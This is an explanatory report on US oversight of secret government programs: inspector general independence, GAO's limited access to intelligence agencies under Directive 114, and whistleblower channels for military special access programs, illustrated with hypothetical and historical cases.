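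Hegseth changed how the Department of Defense handles complaints. In a speech to senior officers on September 30, 2025, he said that people had turned the inspector general system into a weapon, and he promised an end to anonymous complaints and repeat complainants. He also ordered faster screening, so that weak complaints would not stall officers' careers for months. Faster screening is a reasonable aim, since a slow inquiry can harm an innocent person. Ending anonymity is harder to defend, because people on a small program may report only if nobody, including the inspector general, knows who they are. *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reported that good-government groups and lawmakers in both parties feared the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowers.

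That article also reported that the White House budget office, led by Russell Vought, withheld funding from the inspectors general council in the autumn of 2025. The council hosts websites for many inspectors general, and several went offline in October, including pages that people used to submit complaints. Intelligence employees with classified information should not submit it through a public website, but one who does not know how to reach the right office might well start there.

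The council's Integrity Committee handles complaints against inspectors general and their senior staff. In June 2026, GAO reported that this committee had missed deadlines for finishing investigations, discarded complaints that deserved investigation and failed to monitor possible conflicts of interest properly (Lucas, 2026, *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?*). The House Oversight Committee called these significant failures in *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report* (2026). In a letter to the council's chair, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked for a detailed plan to correct them and for ideas on how Congress could help.

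These findings matter to whistleblowers as well as to the people inspectors general investigate. An employee who believes an inspector general buried a complaint to protect an agency head needs somewhere to report that misconduct. If the Integrity Committee discards the report, the employee's best remaining option is to interest a congressional committee in the case.

### Fox's request for criminal investigators

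Fox told the House Intelligence Committee on June 24, 2026, that agencies obstructed his office's work through "delay, deter, deny" tactics. He wrote in his prepared statement that his right of direct access was "merely ornamental" without enforcement. He supported the Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act, a bill that would give his office criminal investigators with law enforcement powers. He described three cases to show why his office needed them.

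| Case | What held it up | Length of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| An employee bought illegal firearm components from a Chinese company | Waiting for the Justice Department to decide against prosecution | 19 months |
| A contractor searched 159 people's security profiles without permission | Coordinating with the FBI before interviewing the contractor | 16 months |
| A former senior official tried to influence contracts worth tens of millions of dollars | Coordinating with the Justice Department before interviewing the official | More than three years |

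The employee in the first case kept their job and clearance throughout the 19 months. In the second case, the profiles contained details that a foreign intelligence service could use to choose people to recruit, and the contractor was not removed until 15 months after the interview.

Fox wrote that the new powers would have resolved all three cases faster, but they would not have helped equally in each. In the first, criminal investigators of his own could have secured evidence sooner, but the Justice Department would still have decided whether to prosecute. They also would not have sped up a contractor's removal, which is an administrative decision. In the second, they might have shortened the wait for the FBI, especially since Fox said that FBI agents often do not know the intelligence community's compartments and unacknowledged programs. In the third, the power to compel testimony, which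 Fox said the bill would provide, might have saved years.

A fourth case is closer to the problem of secret programs. In January 2026, Fox received an urgent concern complaint about how an intelligence agency had investigated several members of the DNI's staff. He asked the agency for its records. When one of his investigators asked the agency's own inspector general about related reviews, that office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had begun a review of the same matter eight days earlier. On the fourteenth day, Fox had to decide whether the complaint was credible without being confident that he had the evidence he needed.

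Criminal investigators would probably have done little to fix this. The agencies may have behaved badly without committing a crime, and Fox would still have been unable to subpoena them for records. He lacked a prompt and honest answer from another agency. Congress could help by setting a deadline for agencies to answer requests about an urgent concern and requiring the ICIG to tell the intelligence committees when an agency misses it. The ICIG's office received 52 urgent-concern complaints in five fiscal years, about ten a year, so this would not be a heavy burden.

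Fox also argued that an ICIG with law enforcement powers could have caught earlier abuses sooner, including the CIA's interrogations. History only partly supports this. Helgerson uncovered the interrogation abuses without those powers because he had informants, records and tapes. In the surveillance case, the NSA's inspector general first needed to be told about the program. Fox separately requested explicit authority to inspect every system, with no exceptions for "novel technologies" or compartments. That authority would improve access more than law enforcement powers would, and it would presumably cover AI systems.

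There is still a good case for the bill. Fox said that 25 other inspectors general already have these powers, and the ICIG oversees the whole intelligence community with a much smaller staff than the inspectors general of large departments. Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Grassley, Crawford Introduce Bill* (2026) argued that the ICIG cannot build a criminal case against people accused of wrongdoing. But the public has heard mainly Fox's side. The hearing was closed, and Legis1 lists Aaron Lukas of the DNI's office as the other witness. The House bill was introduced on June 9 and referred to two committees, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9209 (119th)* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

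### Should the president control the inspectors general?

The constitutional argument for presidential control of inspectors general resembles the one the Justice Department made in 1998 about classified disclosures to Congress. Under this argument, inspectors general use executive power when they demand records and question staff. If the president could not direct or dismiss them, voters could hold nobody responsible for how they used that power. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) made a version of this argument in 1977, under President Carter, when it objected to the bill that became the Inspector General Act. OLC thought that requiring the president to explain a removal to Congress improperly restricted the president's power.

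There is also a practical argument, because an inquiry into a live operation lets more people in on the secret, and an inspector general does not bear the consequences if a leak gets an agent killed. Inspectors general can also be wrong, slow or biased. GAO's findings about the Integrity Committee suggest that they are not very good at policing one another, and Fox himself complained of a "passive culture" among them.

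Recent Supreme Court cases favor the president on the constitutional point. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) and *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court held that Congress could not restrict the president's reasons for dismissing the single head of an agency. *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Court heard in December 2025, concerned a similar restriction for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The inspector general laws impose a much smaller burden. They require the president to wait 30 days and explain the dismissal, but do not restrict the reasons for it, so these cases do not directly settle whether Congress may impose such requirements.

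Defenders of independence can also point out that inspectors general have little power to misuse. They gather facts and make recommendations, and the agency head decides what to do. They cannot cancel a program, dismiss an official or bring a prosecution. An agency head who fears that an inquiry will endanger an operation can already stop the inquiry by giving Congress a classified explanation. The practical argument therefore supports the power to stop a particular inquiry much better than the power to dismiss an inspector general without notice.

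The defenders have the better case for requiring the president to give the intelligence committees 30 days' notice and reasons before dismissing an inspector general. A president with a good reason for the dismissal can explain it to the committees in secret, and the 30 days give the committees time to ask what the inspector general was working on. Without the notice, a president could dismiss an inspector general who had just learned of a dangerous program, and the committees might not find out about it until much later, if at all.

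## What can the Government Accountability Office audit in intelligence and special access programs?

GAO works for Congress, so no agency head can order its auditors to stop, as the DNI or the secretary of defense can with an inspector general. GAO has a legal right to the records of every federal agency, including the CIA, but it cannot sue for records about foreign intelligence, so agencies can still withhold them. Under a 2011 DNI directive, intelligence agencies are to withhold most material about their central work. The Department of Defense gives GAO much more access, including to special access programs, though auditors have waited up to 23 months for its most sensitive documents.

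### The right to records and the power to sue

Under *Availability of information and inspection of records* (31 U.S.C. 716), every agency must give the Comptroller General the information GAO needs about the agency's duties, activities, organization and finances. Under the next section, GAO must evaluate government programs on its own initiative, when either chamber of Congress orders it, or when a committee with jurisdiction asks. Neither section exempts classified work.

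If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can send its head a formal letter. The agency head then has 20 days to describe the record and explain why the agency is withholding it. If GAO still cannot inspect the record, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the president, the attorney general and Congress, among others, and can sue after another 20 days. GAO can also subpoena a contractor's records if a law or an agreement entitles it to see them.

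GAO cannot sue or issue a subpoena in three situations:

- the record relates to activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence;
- another statute specifically exempts the record from disclosure to GAO;
- the president or the White House budget director certifies that the record reveals internal deliberations or law enforcement information, and that disclosing it could substantially impair the government's operations.

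These exceptions prevent GAO from taking an intelligence agency to court for a record, but they do not cancel the agency's duty to provide it, as GAO managing director Henry Hinton explained to Congress (Hinton, 2001, *Observations on GAO Access to Information on CIA Programs and Activities*). On GAO's reading, an agency that refuses a proper request may therefore be breaking the law.

If the Department of Defense ran Gray Heron, the hypothetical submarine program, as an ordinary weapons program, GAO could in principle subpoena the contractor's test reports and sue the secretary of defense for the department's own reports. GAO could do neither if the CIA ran the program as a foreign intelligence activity.

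### Spending on an official's word

Agencies account for some secret spending with only an official's certificate instead of the usual receipts. The U.S. Code section *Auditing expenditures approved without vouchers* lets GAO check whether such spending was lawful and actually took place. GAO may give the results only to the president or the agency head, or to the responsible congressional committees if a discrepancy remains unresolved. The president can exempt sensitive intelligence or law enforcement transactions if an audit would expose an active investigation or endanger its sources.

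The CIA has a separate exemption. A 1949 law lets its director certify spending for confidential, extraordinary or emergency purposes, and GAO cannot audit that money, although the intelligence committees can review it. Hinton noted that this exemption covers only part of the CIA's spending. GAO would still have legal authority to audit the CIA's purchase of an AI system through an ordinary contract.

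### From the CIA audits to the Noriega inquiry

GAO, known until 2004 as the General Accounting Office, audited the CIA's ordinary spending from the agency's early years. In the late 1950s, it proposed also examining whether CIA programs were efficient and effective. The CIA's director agreed but restricted what the auditors could see, and GAO accepted his terms in October 1959. By May 1961, the Comptroller General had concluded that the restrictions made a proper review impossible. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee agreed in July 1962 that GAO should withdraw, and GAO ended all its CIA audits, including the financial ones.

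A later dispute produced the legal argument that agencies have used against GAO ever since. In June 1988, GAO asked the National Security Council how agencies had gathered information about Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, and how that information had affected US policy. GAO wanted to know whether officials gave enough weight to evidence of crimes by foreign leaders. According to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), officials tried to narrow the request, but GAO refused.

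In the Justice Department's *Investigative Authority of the General Accounting Office* (1988), OLC advised the council that it did not have to cooperate. OLC argued that GAO may evaluate only programs carried out "under existing law", which OLC took to mean under statutes. GAO was asking about foreign policy, which, OLC said, the president conducts under the Constitution. OLC also argued that the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 had made the intelligence committees Congress's only route to confidential intelligence information, so GAO could not have any.

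The first argument is fairly narrow. OLC accepted that a request tied to a particular statute, such as one on arms sales, would raise a closer question. The second argument is weaker and would exclude GAO from intelligence information altogether. OLC supported it with statements by senators, President Carter's remarks on signing the act and a Senate report. These show that Congress wanted agencies to report to two committees instead of seven, but not that it meant to exclude its own auditors.

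The timing of the legislation also counts against OLC's view. In April 1980, Congress barred GAO from suing for foreign intelligence records, a limit that made sense only if GAO otherwise had some right to them. OLC's view implies that Congress took that right away six months later without saying so.

### Agencies that cooperated and agencies that did not

In 1994, CIA director James Woolsey approved a memo confirming that the agency would not share information with GAO. According to MuckRock, a news site that publishes government records, the memo described the CIA's approach as a "hard line" and contrasted it with other agencies' approaches. The NSA, for example, had a GAO team working full-time on its premises.

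Hinton's 2001 testimony describes the CIA's practice in more detail. The agency readily briefed GAO on threats such as chemical weapons or drug trafficking, sometimes within two or three weeks, but usually refused requests that looked like oversight of the CIA. When GAO reviewed how agencies disciplined staff, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency let auditors see their personnel files, while the CIA let them read only its regulations. The CIA would not say how many classified computer systems it had. It also refused to discuss its estimates of foreign missile threats, and officials at three other departments told GAO that the CIA had asked them not to cooperate.

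Hinton said these refusals had nothing to do with classification levels, because many GAO staff held the necessary clearances. He spoke for one side of the dispute, but GAO's access at the NSA supports his claim, since that agency's secrets are at least as sensitive.

The newly created Office of the Director of National Intelligence sided with the CIA in 2006. According to POGO's *The Director of National Intelligence is "beyond the GAO's purview"*, the office declined to comment on GAO's recommendations about sharing sensitive but unclassified information, on the ground that GAO should not review intelligence activities. GAO answered that its review concerned information-sharing procedures across the government and did not evaluate intelligence work. *GAO Says It Will Forego Oversight of Intelligence* (Aftergood, 2006) reported that GAO said in June it would continue to take on work directly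 related to intelligence only when an intelligence committee asked.

### Bills to widen access and the veto threat

Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to settle by law whether GAO can audit intelligence agencies. In 1987, Senator John Glenn and Representative Leon Panetta introduced bills to confirm that GAO could audit the CIA. In 2007, a Senate bill, S. 82, would have reaffirmed GAO's authority over the whole intelligence community. David Walker, then Comptroller General, supported the bill in GAO's *Intelligence Reform* (2008).

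Under the safeguards in S. 82, GAO could have examined intelligence sources and methods or covert actions only at the request of the intelligence committees or the party leaders in Congress. Its auditors would have worked in the agencies' offices and used the documents there. Walker mainly wanted to review management subjects such as hiring, contracts and information technology, which GAO already audited elsewhere in the government.

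The FBI's intelligence work makes it part of the intelligence community. In 2010 it cited the 1988 opinion to refuse a GAO review of its counterterrorism program, according to the Federation of American Scientists post *GAO Access to Intel Obstructed by 1988 OLC Opinion*. The opinion was about secret files on a foreign ruler, but Gene Dodaro, then the acting Comptroller General, complained that agencies were applying it even to staffing and job vacancies, which GAO had long audited.

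In February 2010, the House passed an intelligence bill that would have reaffirmed GAO's authority. White House budget director Peter Orszag threatened a veto in a March 15 letter, and Dodaro wrote to the Senate Intelligence Committee three days later to dispute the legal argument. The committee was reportedly willing to give way, but House Speaker Nancy Pelosi insisted on a role for GAO.

Congress compromised in section 348 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010, now in the U.S. Code as *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States*. The section requires the DNI to write a directive on GAO's access after consulting the Comptroller General. The directive must be consistent with GAO's existing right to records, but Congress did not say what that right covers in intelligence work and left the rules to the DNI, who heads the agencies GAO would be auditing.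 The Comptroller General could send comments to Congress but could not block the directive.

### Directive 114, clause by clause

James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, issued Intelligence Community Directive 114, *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2011), which took effect on June 30, 2011. It tells agencies to cooperate with GAO "to the fullest extent possible". Each agency must adopt procedures that presume cooperation, let the lowest suitable level of staff decide on requests, and provide for warning GAO of delays.

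Agencies should generally give GAO three kinds of information: finished intelligence reports that they have already distributed, information about running a government-wide program, and anything public. GAO must first identify the people who will see classified material and confirm that they hold the right clearances. Each agency decides only whether to release material it produced, so a file containing material from three agencies requires the consent of all three.

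The directive's main restriction applies to GAO reviews of "core national intelligence capabilities and activities", which include collection operations, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence operations, and intelligence funding. For these reviews, agencies should generally withhold any information within the intelligence committees' purview. For other reviews, they may provide information case by case. Access therefore depends on the purpose of GAO's review as well as the contents of the document.

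The directive sets a stricter rule for information about covert action or intelligence sources and methods. This information "shall not be provided", without the word "generally" that qualifies the rule on core activities.

The directive also forbids agencies to deny GAO access categorically, or to withhold information only because the national intelligence budget pays for the program. The second ban responded to an argument the Justice Department had made in the FBI dispute. If an agency decides not to release a document, it must look for another way to help GAO. If it still cannot meet the request, it must send GAO a written justification, with a copy to the DNI's office. GAO can ask for a more senior decision within the agency, but the directive provides no appeal outside it.

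The list of core activities covers most of what an intelligence agency does, which weakens the ban on categorical refusals. In practice, an agency must consider each request and explain any refusal, but it can still refuse nearly all requests about core work. FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO* reported that Dodaro welcomed the presumption of cooperation but worried that agencies would read "core" too broadly. A congressional official told the same outlet that he had read the sentence dozens of times and understood it differently each time.

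The directive leaves GAO some things to investigate in the intelligence community, because buildings, hiring and contract management are not on the list of core activities. Kel McClanahan, a lawyer who runs the public interest firm National Security Counselors, goes too far when he argues that it leaves GAO "basically nothing" (McClanahan, 2024, *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*). Dodaro told Congress in 2018 that GAO had recently been able to do some work on facilities and contracts, but that it still needed Congress's help to make the agencies recognize its authority.

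McClanahan's more troubling evidence is a CIA internal regulation on requests that GAO makes on behalf of an intelligence committee. Under it, the CIA generally leaves information about most intelligence activities out of its reply to GAO and sends it directly to the committee. The auditors whom the committee asked to analyze that information see it only if the committee can pass it on.

### Five requests about an AI system

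Suppose the CIA uses an AI system to summarize reports from its agents abroad, and its analysts rely on the summaries. GAO announces a review of how federal agencies buy and test AI, and asks the CIA for five documents. The table shows how the CIA would probably answer under Directive 114.

| Document | Relevant part of the directive | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence assessment of foreign AI purchasing that the CIA has already sent to other agencies | Finished, distributed intelligence | Yes, if relevant to the review |
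| Records showing whether staff completed AI training required across the government | Running a government-wide program | Yes |
| The supplier's contract and delivery schedule | Not listed as core, but the price may count as intelligence funding | Case by case, perhaps without the price |
| Tests showing how often the summaries are wrong | May concern "analytical techniques" | Probably no, if the CIA calls this a review of core activities |
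| The agents' original reports, with details that identify them | Sources and methods | No |

GAO would learn the most about safety from the test results, which are also the hardest case. GAO could argue that checking whether purchased software works is ordinary management, which it reviews at every agency. The CIA could reply that the software's errors reveal how its analysts work. Both arguments are reasonable, but the CIA would decide which one prevails.

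GAO could improve its chances of getting access by presenting the review as one of purchasing and testing, because a study of whether AI was making the CIA's analysis less accurate would plainly be a review of a core activity. GAO could also ask for a briefing on the error rate without the original reports, since the CIA would have to consider such alternatives. But GAO could not then check the rate for itself, and a system that often dropped warnings from its summaries could look reliable if the CIA's testers had missed the same warnings.

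### The Department of Defense's rules for special access programs

The Department of Defense has been more open to GAO, even about intelligence. Its *Government Accountability Office (GAO) and Comptroller General Requests for Access to Records* (2009) tells staff not to deny foreign intelligence information to GAO "categorically", even though GAO may be unable to compel its release, according to FAS's *DoD Should Not "Categorically" Deny GAO Access to Intelligence*. This policy is hard to reconcile with OLC's view that the law bars GAO from such information.

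In July 2010, while the White House was threatening its veto, the Defense Department issued a rule on GAO's access to special access programs, including intelligence ones. FAS's *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs* quotes the rule's two conditions. The GAO employee had to hold the appropriate clearance, and the director of the department's central office for special access programs had to concur. Before deciding, the director had to consult the chair and ranking member of a defense or intelligence committee, but the rule did not require their consent.

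The Department of Defense replaced that directive in September 2024, but GAO still gets access project by project. The new directive requires the central office's director to coordinate with the senior officials who oversee special access programs before revealing program information outside the department. GAO may therefore have to satisfy several officials, including some responsible for the program it wants to audit.

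GAO has published numerous reports on special access programs, many of them unclassified, according to FAS. GAO's *Need for DOD Inspections of Special Access Contracts* examined a contractor's plant where controls on secret documents had deteriorated. The department's permanent security officer at the plant was inexperienced in information security and had too much other work to monitor the documents continuously. GAO concluded that outside inspections twice a year might have prevented the problem. The report shows that auditors can publicly describe a control failure without revealing what the contractor was building.

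GAO also issues classified reports, so its public reports do not show all of its work. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests from the Government Accountability Office* (2025) names two classified reports, one on nuclear forces and another on new Army and Marine Corps units, but does not say whether either covered a special access program.

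GAO carried out 741 reviews involving the department between October 2021 and August 2024 and identified five in which it had faced significant delays in getting information. In the same audit, the inspector general examined three of these five and found that the department had taken 10 to 23 months to provide highly sensitive information. Staff needed internal approvals before releasing war plans and similar documents, but neither they nor GAO had clear guidance on which approvals were necessary.

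Five delays in 741 reviews suggest that the department usually cooperates. But the audit does not give the number of reviews that needed highly sensitive documents, so the delay rate for secret work could be much higher. In the three cases it examined, GAO never sent the formal letter that gives an agency head 20 days to respond, possibly to protect its relationship with the department, on which hundreds of other audits depend. With a 23-month wait, the submarines in a program like Gray Heron could enter service before auditors see the tests.

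### GAO in 2026

The section of the U.S. Code that requires a directive on GAO's access was still in force in April 2026. It is harder to confirm that the 2011 text of Directive 114 still applies unchanged. McClanahan treated it as current in 2024, but the DNI can amend it after consulting the Comptroller General. By law, the DNI must send any amendment to Congress but does not have to publish it.

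GAO has no permanent head. Dodaro's 15-year term ended on December 29, 2025, during a clash with the White House, and President Trump can nominate his successor, as Roll Call's *GAO chief's pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025) reported. Orice Williams Brown, who has worked at GAO for more than 30 years, became acting Comptroller General the next day, according to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*. A GAO staff chart (2026) still listed her as acting head in June.

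The vacancy could last for years. During each of the previous two vacancies, an acting head served for at least two years, according to *The changing of GAO's guard*, an article by the government ethics group CREW. An acting head can continue GAO's ordinary work but may be more reluctant to start a long court fight with an agency. The president will nominate the permanent successor.

Staff losses may matter sooner for AI. *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* (FedScoop) reported that Williams Brown told lawmakers retirements and shrinking resources had hit GAO's information technology group "particularly hard". GAO has its own framework for auditing AI, but applying it to a secret system requires people with both the technical skill and the clearances.

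### Should GAO see more?

The agencies mainly argue that Congress already has committees for this work. The intelligence committees can question officials and review spending that GAO cannot audit, and Congress created them partly to keep secrets within a small group. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said in 1980 that the more sensitive a matter is, the fewer people should know about it. GAO works for many committees, so its audits could also reveal a secret program to lawmakers who would not otherwise know about it.

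The risk of leaks is a good reason to protect an agent's name or a live covert operation, but a weaker reason to withhold a delivery schedule or a software test from auditors with the right clearances. GAO staff face the same penalties for unauthorized disclosure as the staff of the agency they audit, and under S. 82 they would have read the documents in that agency's offices. MuckRock also found that the CIA's 1994 memorandum scarcely mentioned security as a reason for refusing access. Its main argument was that the law allowed the CIA to refuse.

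GAO's supporters reply that the intelligence committees have too few people to audit 18 agencies and offices. McClanahan says that more GAO employees hold clearances for compartmented intelligence than the two committees employ in total. The comparison is rough because many of those employees work on other subjects and committee staff do more than audit. But the CIA memorandum also noted the imbalance, warning that the committees, with their limited resources, might decide to bring GAO in.

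The supporters have the better case on management and testing, but not on sources or covert action. Congress has already made a similar distinction for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites. Since 2016, the office has had to give GAO the cost, schedule and performance information it needs for assessments that the defense or intelligence committees require. A similar law for AI systems would give GAO a strong claim to the test results in the CIA example without giving it access to the agents' reports.

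Congress is partly responsible for GAO's limited role. Hinton and Walker both testified that the intelligence committees had generally not asked GAO to review the intelligence agencies. Dodaro said in 2019 that GAO had more difficulty when other committees made the request. An intelligence committee chairman could ask for an audit of a classified AI system without any new law, but if the system belonged to the CIA, the agency would probably withhold the most useful records from the auditors under its own regulation.

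## How would a problem inside a military special access program be reported?

The ICWPA covers problems in intelligence activities, but many military special access programs buy or operate weapons instead. People who work on those programs depend on three other laws, one each for service members, civilian employees and contractors' staff. These laws mainly protect people from punishment for reporting. None has a procedure like the ICWPA's for getting a secret to someone in Congress who is allowed to hear it, so the Department of Defense inspector general is usually the safest recipient. In 2022, Congress created a stronger channel, but only for reports about unidentified objects and related programs.

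### Where the ICWPA stops

FAS explains that the Department of Defense runs special access programs for intelligence, acquisition (developing and buying equipment) and military operations. An urgent concern under the ICWPA must involve an intelligence activity, so a flaw in a secret aircraft does not qualify just because the aircraft is secret.

Some programs are hard to classify as either military or intelligence. Suppose the Gray Heron submarines also recorded foreign ships' radio signals for the NSA. An engineer could then argue that the failed abort command was a deficiency in an intelligence activity. She could go to the Department of Defense inspector general without settling that question herself, because the inspector general handles both ICWPA complaints from the department's intelligence agencies and ordinary complaints about weapons. But the ICWPA's deadlines of 14 and seven days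 would apply only if her complaint qualified under that act.

### Three laws for three kinds of worker

The law for service members, 10 U.S.C. 1034 (*Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions*), forbids anyone to restrict their communication with lawmakers or inspectors general. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Military Whistleblowers* (2020), it also protects people who are preparing such a communication or are believed to be preparing one. Service members assigned to intelligence agencies have the same protection.

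Congress passed this law after 1987 hearings on service members who said they had been punished for reporting wrongdoing. Around that time, an Air Force colonel questioned whether tests of the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle were realistic. Army officials threatened to reassign him, then backed down after Congress intervened. Any member of Congress could take up his case because the Bradley was not secret. The law does not protect unlawful communications, so an officer who described Gray Heron to a representative without access to the program could lose the law's protection.

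A more detailed law, 5 U.S.C. 2302, covers civilian employees. It protects reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee must reasonably believe the allegation, meaning that a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion.

This law also deals with policy disputes more clearly than the ICWPA. An employee may report even a lawful policy decision if they reasonably believe it reveals one of these problems. If senior officers knew that Gray Heron sometimes did not respond to its abort command but they accepted the risk, a civilian engineer could report their decision as a specific danger to nearby civilian ships.

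The text of section 2302 protects some classified disclosures, although DeVine describes the Whistleblower Protection Act as covering people who work in an unclassified environment. A civilian may give classified evidence to an inspector general, to an official chosen by the agency head, or to the Special Counsel, who leads an independent agency that investigates retaliation against federal employees. The law also protects a classified disclosure to Congress if the information was classified by the head of an agency outside the intelligence community and does not reveal intelligence sources or methods.

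Gray Heron's test results could meet those conditions. However, the word "head" might be a problem, because subordinate officials make many classification decisions. The protection also covers only personnel actions such as dismissal. It does not give a member of Congress access to the program, so the engineer could have a good defense against being fired and still be accused of telling the wrong person.

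Contractors' employees have the weakest position. The U.S. Code's *Contractor employees* bars companies from dismissing or demoting them for disclosing evidence of problems such as gross mismanagement of a defense contract. The permitted recipients include members of Congress, inspectors general, GAO and the officials who manage the contract. But when Congress expanded this law in the defense act for fiscal year 2013, it specified that the changes created no new right to disclose classified information.

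| Who reports | Main law | Classified evidence | Intelligence work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service member | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | May go to Congress or an inspector general if the communication is lawful | Covered |
| Defense Department civilian | 5 U.S.C. 2302 | May go to an inspector general, the Special Counsel or a designated official, and to Congress under the conditions above | Excludes the NSA, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and National Reconnaissance Office |
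| Contractor's employee | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Needs permission from some other law or rule | Excludes disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities, or learned while working for those agencies |

The president can exclude further units from section 2302 if their main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but must do so before the personnel action in dispute. A separate section of the U.S. Code bans reprisals against employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies. An engineer whose company builds torpedoes for the Navy and satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office may therefore come under different laws depending on the project.

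The U.S. Code's *Secrecy agreements used in intelligence activities* requires a secrecy agreement for someone outside the government who works on an intelligence-related activity to state that it does not bar disclosures to Congress. Yet the Defense Department's own instruction bars contractor employees from giving special access material to Congress without approval from the department's central office for these programs. A contractor's engineer can avoid testing which rule prevails by going to the inspector general.

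### What the defense committees learn

The main law on reporting special access programs to Congress, 10 U.S.C. 119, dates from December 1987. The Defense Department may not start a program until 30 days after it notifies the defense committees. The U.S. Code also calls for two annual reports. One, due by February 1, justifies each new program, estimates its cost and identifies similar existing programs. The other, due by March 1, briefly describes every program in the budget, including its major milestones, past spending and expected costs.

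These reports would help a committee notice a program that was late or expensive, but the law does not require them to include test results. Gray Heron's abort failures might appear only as a delay to its sea trials, or not at all if the trials stayed on schedule.

The duty to send the annual reports may also have lapsed. A note still in the Code in August 2025 gives its end date as December 31, 2021. The department may have kept sending the reports anyway, and the committees can ask for the same information before they approve a program's funding. The note does not affect the department's duty to notify the committees 30 days before a program starts.

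The secretary may waive normal reporting only case by case, and a waiver leaves only the committees' leaders informed. The waiver applies to the reports, not to the 30-day rule. Read literally, the law therefore entitles the full committees to know that even a waived program is about to start. In practice, the department confines knowledge of waived programs to committee leaders and a few staff, which suggests that it considers notice to the leaders sufficient.

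Officials can also restrict a program without making it a special access program, by using what the department calls alternative compensatory control measures. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* applies similar reporting rules to these programs, but in an emergency the secretary can start one immediately and notify the committees within 10 days. A 2021 addition bars the secretary and the DNI from reducing the defense committees' access to any classified program within their jurisdiction. The committees could cite this rule if officials shut them out in response to a whistleblower, but it sets no penalty.

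### Finding a recipient with access

Suppose the secretary has waived Gray Heron and a civilian test engineer wants to tell Congress about the abort command. Almost nobody there except the committees' leaders is allowed to hear her. She probably does not know which staff members have access, and she cannot ask around, because confirming that an unacknowledged program exists is itself a disclosure.

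The engineer could ask a defense committee's security manager for a secure meeting about a restricted program, without naming the program. But section 119 covers reports from the secretary, not from employees, so it doesn't require the committee to arrange a meeting or anyone in the department to tell her whom she may speak to. An intelligence employee can wait months for security guidance, as the Gabbard complaint showed, but section 119 gives the engineer no formal right even to request it.

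The inspector general is a better place to report first. The department's 2010 directive on special access programs, which it replaced in 2024, required the inspector general to maintain a dedicated group of trained staff to inspect, investigate and audit these programs. With such a group in place, the office does not have to find suitable investigators when a complaint arrives. But these investigators do not automatically have access to every program. If none of them has access to Gray Heron, the office must obtain it for someone, and the request may alert the program's managers before anyone has secured the evidence.

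The engineer should first ask the inspector general for a secure way to deliver the details. The inspector general has used a complaint site on a Top Secret network, but many users of that network have no access to Gray Heron. With the details, the inspector general could examine the test records and report the findings to the committee leaders, unless the secretary used the power to stop the inquiry on national security grounds.

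### The A-12 aircraft

In January 1988, weeks after section 119 became law, the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for its carriers. It was a special access program with a price ceiling of about $4.8 billion. On April 26, 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney gave Congress a favorable account of the program and recommended buying 620 aircraft. On June 1, the two companies told the Navy that the first flight would be late, the cost would exceed the ceiling, and they could not absorb the loss.

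The Navy asked Chester Paul Beach, one of its senior lawyers, to find out why Cheney had not known. Beach reported in November 1990 that signs of trouble had been available before Cheney's testimony. Analysts had used the companies' cost data to project large overruns, but the program manager gave his superiors an estimate close to the best case, and more senior officials did not press him on it. Cheney canceled the A-12 on January 7, 1991, before one had flown.

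Secrecy made this failure more likely, because access limits kept out many engineers and cost specialists who could have challenged the optimistic estimate. But it was not the only cause, and perhaps not the main one. The analysts who projected the overruns already had access. Beach blamed pressure on officials to be optimistic, which he called an "abiding cultural problem". Giving more people access would not have helped much if their supervisors had ignored them too.

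The case also shows a weakness in section 119. The committees get their reports from the department, so a secretary who has the wrong figures will pass them on to Congress even when reporting honestly. An analyst who took the competing estimate to an inspector general or to a lawmaker with access could have corrected the account Congress received. When the A-12 companies eventually went to court over who was to blame, they argued that the government had withheld from them what it had learned about stealth technology in other programs. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that courts could not decide that claim without exposing state secrets.

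### David Grusch's complaint

David Grusch, a former Air Force officer, was working at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency when he filed a complaint with the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) in May 2022. He alleged that officials had concealed information about unidentified craft from Congress and that he had suffered reprisals for reporting this. Leslie Kean and Ralph Blumenthal reported in *The Debrief* in June 2023 that the ICIG had found the complaint credible and urgent, and that the complaint had gone to the congressional intelligence committees.

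Grusch could use the ICWPA because he was an intelligence employee and because withholding important information about an intelligence activity from Congress can be an "urgent concern." Someone who suspects that officials have hidden a military program from Congress might use the same argument, but only if the program is connected to intelligence.

Grusch's former law firm said the ICIG had found credible the allegation that someone had improperly concealed information from Congress. The firm also said the complaint had not covered the specifics Grusch later discussed in public. Many people still took the ICIG's finding as support for his most dramatic claim, that the government had recovered craft of nonhuman origin.

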